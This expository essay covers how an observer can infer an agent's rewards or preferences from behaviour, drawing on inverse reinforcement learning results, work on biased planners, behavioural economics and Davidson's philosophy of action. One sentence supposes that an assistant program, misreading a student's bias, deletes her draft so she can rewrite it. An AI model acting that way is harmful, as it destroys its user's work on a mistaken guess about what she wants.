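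Suppose the observer greases the floor at A, so that half of the robot's attempts to step forward fail, leaving it in place. The altered reward gives 4.5 for stepping forward from A, and if this applies to failed attempts too, the robot can gain more than it later loses. It would then shuttle between A and B forever. With the true reward, it would still go to the goal. Watching the robot on the greased floor therefore lets the observer rule out the altered reward, but it doesn't show how the goal compares with B. To learn that, the observer would have to make the step from B unreliable as well.

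This test works only if the robot is rewarded for attempting a move, whether or not it succeeds. Cao and colleagues assume this by making rewards depend on the state and the action but not on the next state. If the robot gets 4.5 only for arriving at B, the bonuses and deductions cancel again, with or without grease. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies whatever the transition probabilities. An observer who allows for rewards that depend on the next state therefore can't expose the altered reward by changing the floor, and has to change the discount factor instead. As with the dinner guest and the apple, the observer must decide whether trying to reach B and arriving there are different things to the robot.

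Rolland and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated grid of 100 squares, with rewards that depend on the state and the action. Some of the agent's moves took it to a random neighbouring square. The researchers could recover the reward function up to a constant by watching agents in two grids, one with 20 percent of moves randomised and the other with 40 percent. They could also do so by keeping that share fixed and changing the discount factor.

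### What the agent can't influence

Suppose the robot works outdoors and gets a reward of 3 whenever the sun shines. It can't affect the weather, so it gets this reward whatever it does and behaves exactly like a robot that is indifferent to sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. This is a serious limitation because prices, weather and other people's demands often change this way.

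An observer can still make good predictions without fully recovering the reward function. Rolland and colleagues added wind to their grid, which blew the agent an extra square in one of four directions. Watching agents under different wind patterns narrowed down the reward function, but agents beyond the fourth added nothing. The reward function inferred from those four was still wrong, but it gave the right policy for a wind pattern that none of the four had faced.

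Data from some environments are enough to predict an entropy-regularised agent's policy in a new one exactly when observing the agent there would reveal nothing further about its rewards. For example, an observer can predict a robot's route on a cloudy day without knowing whether it likes sunshine, but would need to know this if the robot could move to a sunnier town.

Rolland and colleagues also simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. By observing the firm at two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, they could predict its decisions at a volatility of 0.6, even though much of its reward function remained undetermined. When they assumed the reward function was a weighted sum of the firm's output, existing capital and new investment, they could recover it exactly. For a real firm, this result would be reliable only if those three quantities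 were the right ones.

### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general way to decide whether ambiguity about an agent's reward function matters. If two reward functions would produce the same data, no amount of those data can distinguish them. The observer doesn't need to distinguish them if they give the same answer in his intended use, and the data are good enough for that use when this is true of every such pair.

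They then work out which reward functions are interchangeable. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes:

- potential shaping;
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same.

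As an example of the last change, suppose a door leads to a garden or a street with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for the garden and 0 for the street give the same predictions as rewards of 1 for each, until somebody changes the door so that it always leads to the street.

A larger group of reward functions agree on the best policies but may rank the others differently. Here is what each kind of difference does to an observer's predictions, if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to:

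| How the two reward functions differ | Best policy, same conditions | Ranking of all policies, same conditions | Best policy if actions lead elsewhere | Best policy with a new discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by a positive number | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same | May differ |
| Reward moved between chance results | Same | Same | May differ | Same |
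| Any other change that keeps the same actions best | Same | Differs | May differ | May differ |

The last row is a problem mainly with agents that never err. Suppose the robot loses 1 each time it waits at A. A perfect planner would still walk straight to the goal. But if somebody locked the door to the goal, this robot would rather wait at B, while a robot with the original reward wouldn't mind where it waited. An entropy-regularised robot would show the difference even with the door open, because it sometimes waits at A, and the penalty makes it do so less often. An observer can learn from these occasional poor choices, provided that it knows how they arise.

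Skalse and Abate conclude that, for the three most common models of how agents choose, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the observer uses the reward function in the environment where he inferred it. They also conclude that nobody can guarantee that the reward function will work in a new environment. The experiments on wind and investment are consistent with this, because Rolland and colleagues had data from several environments and asked about one particular new one. An observer can use their condition to determine when such data are enough.

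### What to vary in an experiment

More runs under the same conditions give a better estimate of the policy but can't reduce the ambiguity that remains once the policy is known. An observer who can design an experiment should start by varying how much the future counts. He can't adjust a person's patience directly, but he can end the task at random. If each step has a 44 percent chance of being the last, a discount factor of 0.9 effectively becomes about 0.5, assuming the person doesn't mind the interruption itself.

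A known deadline can also help distinguish the true reward from the altered one. On the last move, the agent has no later moves to plan for, so its choice depends only on the immediate reward and the value of finishing in each place. Suppose finishing anywhere adds no value and λ is 1. With one move left at B, a robot with the true reward steps to the goal more often than it stays, while a robot with the altered reward stays about 33 times as often as it steps to the goal. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which watching an agent approach a deadline determines its reward function up to a constant, as long as the rewards don't change over time. In the corridor, many runs of three moves starting from A would be enough.

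The observer should also vary where actions lead, and give the agent choices that connect every state he wants to compare. To find out whether the robot likes sunshine, he has to let it choose between a sunny place and a shady one, because just watching it in different weather won't reveal its preference.

Small variations may satisfy the rank conditions and still be of little use. If two discount factors are nearly equal, a slight error in estimating the policies can produce a large error in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate show that mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can also badly distort the result. However, the rank conditions depend only on the transition probabilities and the discount factors, so an observer who knows these can check, before watching the agent, whether an experiment could identify the reward function.

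## Telling unusual desires from mistakes

Suppose a woman plays chess online every evening and loses every game. She may be trying to win and playing badly, or she may be losing on purpose, perhaps because she enjoys cheering up strangers. A losing move is a mistake only if she wants to win. An observer therefore can't identify her mistakes until he knows what she wants, which is what he hoped to learn from her moves.

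The observer could offer the player 100 euros to win her next game. If she wins, she evidently had the skill already, and he may conclude that she used to lose on purpose. But she may have wanted to win all along and only started to concentrate when money was at stake. Changing the conditions helped with the robot in the corridor because we assumed that it planned well. Here, the observer can't interpret any test without an assumption about how the player makes mistakes.

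### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state this problem formally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into the policy *p*(*R*) that the agent follows. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors. The observer sees a policy π and looks for a *p* and an *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so the observer could learn nothing from further experiments.

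Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits the agent's behaviour. For any reward function *R*, let *p* be the planner that ignores its input and always returns the agent's policy π. Then *p*(*R*) = π. The proof is trivial, but the result matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. A helper's regret is the reward it forgoes by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and others that, whatever the helper does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible. Since every reward function fits the agent's behaviour, the observer can't rule that one out.

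A planner that ignores what the agent wants seems contrived, so it is natural to look for the simplest explanation instead. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that some absurd explanations are very simple. The first three rows below are their "degenerate" pairs, and the last reverses both signs in the sensible explanation that the chess player wants to win and plays badly:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the chess player |
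|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always follows π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and simply makes these moves |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move she makes in each position, 0 for any other | She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move she makes in each position, 0 for any other | She always makes the move she likes least |
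| −*p*, which treats every reward function as its opposite | −*R* | She wants to lose, but plans as if she wanted to win, and does that badly |

The last row fits because the two minus signs cancel. The planner −*p* makes the same moves given −*R* as *p* makes given *R*.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Their argument goes like this:

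1. From any planner and reward function that fit, a short program can recover π by running the planner on the reward function.
2. From π, another short program can write out any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. If these conversions add at most *c* bits, each degenerate pair is at most *c* bits longer than the simplest explanation that fits.
4. If reversing both signs also adds at most *c* bits, the sensible explanation and its opposite differ by at most *c* bits, since reversing the signs again restores the original.

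For example, if the sensible explanation takes 10,000 bits and *c* is 50, its opposite takes between 9,950 and 10,050 bits. Each degenerate pair takes at most 10,050 bits, and perhaps far fewer.

Each of these steps is proved, but only for programming languages that Armstrong and Mindermann call "reasonable", meaning those that can express the conversions briefly. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and every other explanation is very long. There is no agreed definition that excludes such languages.

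Even a small *c* can make a large difference. The usual way to favour simple explanations is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as the other. Those ten bits could favour the opposite of the sensible explanation just as easily as the sensible one, depending on the programming language and not on anything the player did.

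Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue informally that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study of Allais's gambles, participants differed on which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for separating human desires from human errors, despite a very long search.

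None of this is conclusive. The policy already contains the facts about chocolate and wine, and there may be a simple rule nobody has thought of. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it alone makes simplicity a poor guide to whether the chess player wants to win or lose. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy.

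An observer who can look inside the agent may do better. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She pays to see his cards. If she estimated her chances from the cards on the table, she expected to win and probably wants the money. If she estimated them from Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and may want to flatter him. Her decision is the same in both cases, but the calculations behind it use different evidence. To tell the calculations apart, the observer has to know that what looks like an estimate of her chances really is one, which is much harder in a brain than in labelled computer code.

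Otherwise, the observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

### Building particular errors into the model

One way to do this is to state explicitly which errors the agent may make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55 now, so the agent prefers 100 dollars today. But it prefers 110 dollars in 31 days, worth about 3.4 now, to 100 dollars in 30 days, worth about 3.2, so it will make plans and later abandon them.

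In their main example, a person walks through a small town looking for lunch. She passes up the nearer branch of a doughnut chain, sets off towards a vegetarian café, and ends up in another branch of the same chain on the way. Here is a version with invented numbers and *k* = 1. A doughnut is worth 6 on arrival, and the café is worth *C* one step after arrival:

| | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the way | Café |
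|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Value to her at the start | 2 | 1.5 | *C*/7 |
| Value to her at the door of the second shop | 1 | 6 | *C*/4 |

She heads for the café only if *C* is above 14, and she gives in to the doughnuts only if *C* is below 24. The observer can therefore infer that she values the café more than twice as much as the doughnut she ate. If she had foreseen the temptation, she might have taken a longer route round the second shop, as some agents in Evans and colleagues' work do.

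Their program compares many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, and gives more weight to those that make the observed walks likely. Given three walks in which someone chose the doughnut chain twice and the café once, it calculated a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model that left out temptation would infer that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 percent of them thought she preferred the café.

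That is only 27 people out of 50, so it's weak evidence that most people reason as the program does. Other participants explained a single walk in their own words, without knowing whether the walker knew the town. They cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. One suggested that the walker hadn't known about the nearer shop. Because the walker was imaginary, the experiment could show only that the program and the participants make similar assumptions. The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations because the list of agents it was given doesn't include one who seeks out the worst restaurant.

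An observer who assumes the wrong biases can badly misread a person's preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late because she underestimated the work. An observer who allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and a program designed to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

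If the observer knows the agent's bias, he can learn more about her preferences than if she planned perfectly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), an agent can approach either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational agent avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

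### Learning the errors from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, and tested two further assumptions: that the observer knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks, or that the agent is close to optimal.

They tested these on 12 simulated agents in small mazes. Six of the agents planned perfectly, looked only a short way ahead, misjudged risks or discounted hyperbolically, and the other six did the same with random noise added. A neural network inferred each agent's rewards from its behaviour. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the most it could have earned:

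| What the network assumed about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned from behaviour, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from behaviour, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without an assumption that the agent was at all good at getting what it wanted, the network learned almost nothing useful about the agent's rewards. Yet it predicted behaviour well. When the researchers moved the walls of the mazes, this version predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner.

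Shah and colleagues concluded that the drawbacks of learning the planner outweigh the benefits, because a neural network plans only approximately. When they replaced the network with an almost exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour, the score for the optimal agent rose to 98.1 percent. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic. The almost exact planner did better than the learned ones for all six agents without noise, but it did very badly with some of the noisy agents, and its average over all 12 agents was only 71.9 percent. Real people's choices vary, so the noisy agents are probably a better guide to how the methods would work on people. However, all the agents were simulated, and their biases stayed the same from task to task, which Shah and colleagues admit is a strong assumption about people.

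### How wrong the model may be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so an observer needs to know which errors in his model he can live with. Skalse and Abate answer this for three common models. One assumes that the agent always takes the best action. The Boltzmann model applies the logit rule to each action's long-run value, calculated as if every later action will be the best one. The third is the entropy-regularised agent, which allows for its own later randomness. If the observer knows the environment and the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be trusted in these cases:

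| What the observer assumes | It gives the right best policies if | It ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | The agent does exactly that, and uses every best action | Never, except in trivial cases |
| Boltzmann | The agent takes the best actions most often in every state | Only the amount of noise is wrong |
| Entropy-regularised | A condition holds that has no simple description | Only the amount of noise is wrong |

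An observer using the Boltzmann model can therefore often infer an agent's preferences correctly even when the model is somewhat wrong about the agent's mistakes. If a chess player plays the best move more often than any other in every position, the observer can work out that she wants to win, even if the rest of her moves don't follow the logit rule. But the model can fail when the most common action isn't the best one. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An observer using the Boltzmann model would infer that this person wants to smoke.

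None of the three models can guarantee a good result if the assumed discount factor or effects of actions are even slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a reward function and its exact opposite are 1 apart. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. Small errors in the observed policy are worse, because the models then can't guarantee any distance below 1.

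These are worst cases, and some are unlikely. The proof about small errors in the policy uses agents who hardly care what happens. If someone takes coffee 50.1 percent of the time, a tiny error in the estimate can make her seem to prefer tea. Skalse and Abate suggest ruling out reward functions that are nearly flat. Restricting the candidate reward functions can also help with the discount factor. If the observer knows that only one step in a task carries reward, he will find the best policy even with the wrong discount factor. Their results show that an observer can't assume a nearly correct model gives nearly correct desires, but they don't show how often that assumption fails.

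### Whether true preferences lie beneath the errors

So far we have assumed that the agent has a reward function and that errors hide it. Economists who study human welfare disagree about whether people have anything like one.

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that doesn't require deciding which choices are mistakes. It ranks *x* above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, however the options are presented. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is, but never takes crackers if she can have either. The criterion ranks cake and fruit above crackers but doesn't rank cake against fruit. Its rankings can't be circular, because if she never took *y* when *x* was available, never took *z* when *y* was, and never took *x* when *z* was, she could take nothing from a tray with all three.

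Because the criterion is this cautious, it can rank fewer of a person's options the more easily presentation sways her. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the observer discard choices if he has separate evidence that the person misunderstood them. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking the wrong way, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car. In the chess case, if the player always makes a losing move when a winning one is available, the criterion ranks the losing move higher unless the observer has evidence that she misread the position.

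Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 to the wider practice of correcting people's choices to recover their true preferences. They argued that economists who do this assume each person has an inner, perfectly rational agent whose consistent preferences are distorted by the person's psychology, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Even with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, the cafeteria customer might still feel more like cake when she sees the cake first. She would be making no error of reasoning, so there may be no answer to which food she really prefers.

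This objection is convincing for cake and fruit, where the customer believes nothing false and breaks no rule of her own, but less so for the tourists, who wanted to cross safely and were wrong about the traffic. It largely doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel when they leave cake and fruit unranked. It applies more when they discard a choice, because they then need a standard for what counts as a misunderstanding. Such a standard is easy to supply for mistakes of fact but much harder for the influence of a display.

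### Letting people correct themselves

An observer could also show the chess player her lost games and let her take moves back. If she takes back the blunders, that is evidence that she was trying to win.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a laboratory experiment on this principle. They described axioms of rational choice as general rules and gave participants an incentive to report which rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule she had selected, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let her reconsider.

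Sixty percent of participants selected all six axioms, and only 3.6 percent selected none. To check whether people would agree to any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered six control axioms. Of the participants, 64.5 percent selected none of these. On average, people selected about 5.1 of the six real axioms and 0.7 of the six controls, so they weren't agreeing with everything.

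Many participants then revised their lottery choices to fit the axioms. In their 2019 working paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck reported that a majority did so and concluded that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes correlated with response times and measures of cognition, which gives some support to their conclusion.

According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), a weakness of this and similar experiments is that they all involve some "education" or "preaching". A participant who has just endorsed a rule and then learns that she has broken it may change her choice to avoid looking foolish. The control axioms show that people were selective about the rules, but don't remove this pressure. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden could add that a participant who revises may be forming a new preference on the spot, not uncovering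 an existing one. Violations that people keep after reflection are easier to interpret. They suggest that the participant doesn't accept the axiom as a standard for her choices, at least in that case.

An observer also needs to know which choice she changed, because each change implies a different attitude to the money. Someone who makes the usual pair of choices in Allais's problem can satisfy the independence axiom either by giving up the certain million or by switching to the 11 percent chance of one million. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning five million has utility 1, the first change implies that one million has a utility of at most 10/11, and the second implies that it has a utility of at least 10/11.

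## Predicting choices at other times and in other settings

An observer can know why someone acted and still not know what she will do next time. The coffee drinker took tea before an important meeting because she wanted to stay calm. Before her next meeting she may want to stay calm just as much, but if she has slept badly, she may want caffeine more.

### Why an explanation is not a law

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, argues that this problem affects every explanation that cites a desire. In the essay "Psychology as Philosophy", he considers a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette. The man generally will eat one if he gets the chance and no other desire overrides this one. Davidson contrasts this generalisation with the law for how fast a body falls in a vacuum. A physicist can check for air before she drops the body, and she knows how to allow for any she finds. But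 an observer can often learn that no other desire overrode the man's wish for an omelette only by seeing him eat it.

Suppose the man is also on a diet and late to meet a friend. If he eats the omelette, the observer can infer that his desire for it was stronger than his competing desires that morning, but not by how much, so the observer can't say what the man would have done if the friend had been waiting in the rain. Davidson says in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" that what we later call *the* reason for an act was often, to the person acting, one consideration among many. An observer can cite that one consideration to explain the act afterwards, but would have to weigh all of them to predict it.

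The act also affects which desires the observer attributes to the man. If he leaves the omelette, the observer may decide that he never much wanted it, and so keep the supposed law. Part of Davidson's case, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, is that we can't use the act to test a law about the desire if we also use it to decide whether the man had the desire.

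Davidson still thinks that desires cause actions. Someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain of the cause without knowing a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*, Davidson rejects only strict laws about the mind and allows rougher ones that hold other things being equal, so some prediction is still possible.

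In "Hempel on Explaining Action", Davidson asks what we can predict from such an explanation. His example is US President Gerald Ford compromising on an energy bill to please the voters. Davidson says we learn a lot about Ford from this, but almost nothing about people generally. Even predictions about Ford hold only while he wants to please the voters. To judge how long that will be, we need general knowledge of how long such desires last and what changes them, which the explanation doesn't supply.

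### Suppes's reply

In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) replied that physics doesn't meet Davidson's standard either. Physicists also rely on statistical laws, study systems they can't isolate from outside influences, and disturb what they measure. Davidson had accepted that some physical laws are statistical, but said that physical theories specify precise probabilities, while generalisations about reasons and actions don't.

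Suppes answered with a model of children learning a mathematical concept. A child who hasn't grasped the concept guesses correctly with probability *p*. After each trial she grasps it with probability *c*, and from then on she always answers correctly. The share of children who are right on trial *n* should therefore be

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If *p* is 1/2 and *c* is 1/5, the model predicts that about 80 percent of the children will be right on the fifth trial and that one in six will never make a mistake. Researchers can therefore estimate *p* and *c* from the rate of improvement, then test the model against the share of children who never make a mistake.

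This is a good example of an exact statistical law in psychology, but the model doesn't include competing desires, so it can't represent a child who knows the answer but would rather annoy the teacher. Suppes's remarks about experimental design are more relevant. Davidson had worried that a man who takes an apple rather than a pear may want the apple, the red thing or the thing on his left. Suppes replied that a physicist watching particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes, and that experimenters have developed ways to do so.

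An observer can deal with rival desires in a similar way. Before breakfast, the observer can use gambles to measure how much the man wants to eat the omelette, keep to his diet and have his friend's company, and then predict what the man will do. This prediction could be false, so it isn't a truism. But it assumes that the man's desires don't change between the measurement and breakfast, and Davidson's experiments had made him doubt such assumptions.

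### Questions that change the answers

Davidson and the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith offered people every pair from a small set of options, and repeated the same offers over a series of sessions. The options were complicated enough that people couldn't remember their earlier choices, and nobody was paid until the end. At first, people made some circular choices, but these gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent.

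Davidson concluded that merely making choices alters later choices. A theory like Ramsey's describes someone's preferences at a single moment, so it could not predict accurately even under the most careful controls. Davidson could not find a formal theory to explain the change, and he gave up experimental psychology.

He also combined each person's choices from all the sessions and treated the option they chose more often from each pair as their real preference. This removed almost all the circles. Davidson took it as a sign that people had consistent values from the start and became better at acting on them. That is possible, but the result is weak evidence for it. If the later sessions were nearly free of circles, they would tend to dominate the totals even if people had worked out their rankings only while answering.

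A better test would give different people the pairs in different orders. If people already have settled values, the order shouldn't affect their final rankings, but it might if they form their preferences as they answer.

Other experiments show that an opening question can have a lasting effect. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked some people whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. They then asked everyone for the lowest payment they would accept to hear noises of various lengths. People wanted more money for longer noises, as one would expect if they had a settled dislike of the noise. But those first asked about 50 cents demanded more throughout.

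Psychologists call preferences like these "constructed". An observer who saw only one person's answers would find them orderly, and could probably predict her next answer in the same session. He would have much less reason to expect her to name the same price next month, after a different opening question. The problem should be smaller for familiar options, because someone who has drunk coffee every day for 20 years already knows whether she likes it.

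### How stable measured preferences are

Researchers usually study stability by testing the same people twice and correlating the results. A correlation of 1 means the first test perfectly predicts how people differ on the second, and 0 means it doesn't help to predict this. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* (2025), the usual standards are a correlation of about 0.8 between a test and its repeat a week or two later, and of 0.5 or more between two different tests of the same thing.

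In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), Meier and Sprenger studied patience at a Boston centre that helped people on low and moderate incomes file their taxes. In 2007 and again in 2008, they offered people 22 choices between 50 dollars and a smaller, earlier payment. One person in ten received the payment they had chosen in one of the questions. The overall pattern across about 1,400 sets of orderly answers was almost the same in both years. Individuals could still have changed, if some became more patient while others became less so.

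The evidence about individuals comes from 203 people who gave orderly answers in both years. They made the same choice 73 percent of the time, whereas unrelated answers would have matched about half the time. The correlation between the two years was 0.46 for single choices, 0.36 for an estimate of how much each person favoured immediate payments, and 0.25 for an estimate of how steeply they discounted each month of delay.

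These figures may overstate how stable people's patience was. In the whole sample, 23 percent of people never chose the later payment and 16 percent never chose the earlier one. Someone who would take 14 dollars today over 50 dollars in six months could become less patient without changing any answers. The people who came back for a second year were also older and better off than the rest, and may have had more settled lives.

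For risk, the best-known study is by Renato Frey and colleagues, who gave about 1,500 people 39 measures of risk taking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* summarises the results. A general factor, which reflects what the measures have in common, accounted for 61 percent of the variation that the researchers' model could explain. Seven narrower factors, for areas such as health, traffic and lotteries, accounted for the rest. When 109 of the participants repeated the tests after six months, their new scores on the general factor correlated with their old ones at 0.85. The correlations were much lower for many of the tasks in which people actually made risky choices.

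Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found the same contrast in a much larger body of data, with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that isn't random error:

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind |
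|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported behaviour | Number of days in the past week with an alcoholic drink | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choice task | Share of risky choices among lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The averages hide large differences. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, but reports of unethical behaviour had a reliability of only 0.18. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age.

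Measures of different kinds hardly agreed, with average correlations of about 0.1 or less. Random error alone can't explain this. Even with such error, two measures of the same thing should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for self-descriptions and choice tasks is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed. An observer who knows how someone chooses among lotteries therefore has little basis for predicting how much she will drink or how fast she will drive.

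Some choice tasks do better. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) reports that two tasks gave stable estimates of people's attitudes to delay and risk, and that these estimates correlated well with what people said about their financial decisions. Both tasks concern money, so this fits the pattern that predictions are better within one area of life than across several.

### Why a later choice may differ

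A low correlation doesn't show that people's tastes have changed. Suppose an observer offers the coffee drinker coffee or tea for a few weeks in January and again in June. She mostly takes coffee in January and mostly tea in June. At least five explanations are possible, and each predicts something different:

| Why her choices differ | What the observer should find |
|---|---|
| Her tastes changed | She still takes tea when he recreates the January mornings |
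| Her circumstances changed | She goes back to coffee when he recreates those mornings |
| He saw too few choices to measure her preference well | One week in January differs from another as much as January does from June |
| He asked her the night before in January but on the spot in June, when the taste of tea tempts her | She picks coffee again when he asks the night before |
| His questions in January led her to form a new preference | Similar people whom he didn't question in January show no such change |

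Meier and Sprenger used people's tax records to check for some changes in circumstances. Changes in income, employment and family size didn't predict whose answers would change, which suggests that much of the instability was error. But tax records leave out some things that might make someone less patient, such as an illness or a private debt.

Meier and Sprenger also used their estimate of how often people err to calculate the correlation they would expect if people's preferences never changed. The actual correlations were high by that standard. However, their model assumed that everyone had the same preferences in a given year, so their estimate of error may include real differences between people, which would make the expected correlation too low.

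A third test soon after the first would help separate random error from changes in preferences. Suppose people's answers correlate at 0.50 after a week and 0.45 after a year. If nobody's preferences changed in the first week, and random error is the same size in every test, the underlying preferences correlate at 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, over the year. If the correlation after a year were 0.10, the underlying preferences would correlate at only 0.2. As with choices repeated within a session, people may remember their earlier answers, which would make the error look smaller than it is.

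### Plans that reverse

Someone who weighs immediate rewards heavily can change her choice without changing her preferences in the way the other explanations require. Meier and Sprenger use a model in which a payment today counts in full and a payment *t* months away counts for βδᵗ of its value. Their estimates for 2007 were about 0.71 for β and 0.95 for δ. With these numbers, here is how someone compares 35 dollars with 50 dollars a month later:

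- If she can have the 35 dollars today, the 50 dollars are worth 50 × 0.71 × 0.95, or about 34 dollars, so she takes the 35.
- If both payments are at least six months away, β reduces them equally. The comparison is then between 35 and 50 × 0.95, or about 48, so she plans to wait.

Six months later, when the 35 dollars become available, she takes them. An observer who recorded only her plan would have predicted that she would wait. One who knew β and δ would have predicted both the plan and the reversal. In this sense, her preferences are stable even though her ranking of the two payments changes.

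The answers in Boston roughly fit this model. About 55 percent of people preferred 35 dollars today to 50 dollars in a month, but only about 40 percent preferred 35 dollars in six months to 50 dollars in seven. However, Meier and Sprenger compared answers that people gave on the same day, and did not observe anyone abandoning a plan. They also sent even the immediate payments by post, so they may have underestimated the appeal of getting money immediately.

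Observing a reversal directly would have required offering people the choice in advance and again when the earlier payment came due. Even then, someone might switch because she had lost her job. The observer could check for this by also asking her about payments a further six months away. If she switched only because she weighs immediate rewards heavily, she should again plan to wait for the larger payment, but if she now needs money more urgently, she may plan to take the smaller one.

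### The case for assuming stable tastes

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as fixed and much the same for everyone. When people's behaviour changes, they said, economists should look for a change in prices, incomes or something else that limits what people can do. The main reason, as Meier and Sprenger summarise it, is that if tastes can change freely, a change in tastes can explain any change in behaviour. If someone buys less coffee, an economist could always say that she has gone off it, whereas the claim that the price went up could turn out to be false.

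Stigler and Becker applied the idea even to cases that seem to be about taste. For example, a person who listens to a lot of classical music often wants to hear more of it. On their account, her taste for music is the same as before, but she has become better at appreciating it, so each hour of listening gives her more of what she always wanted.

This explanation loses some of the testability that fixed tastes were supposed to provide, because her skill at appreciating music, unlike a price, is not on record. An economist who can assume whatever skill fits her behaviour is as free as one who can assume whatever tastes fit it. He can avoid this by tying the skill to something he can measure, such as the hours of music she has already heard. He might then make a prediction that could prove false, such as that she will lose some of her interest after a year without music.

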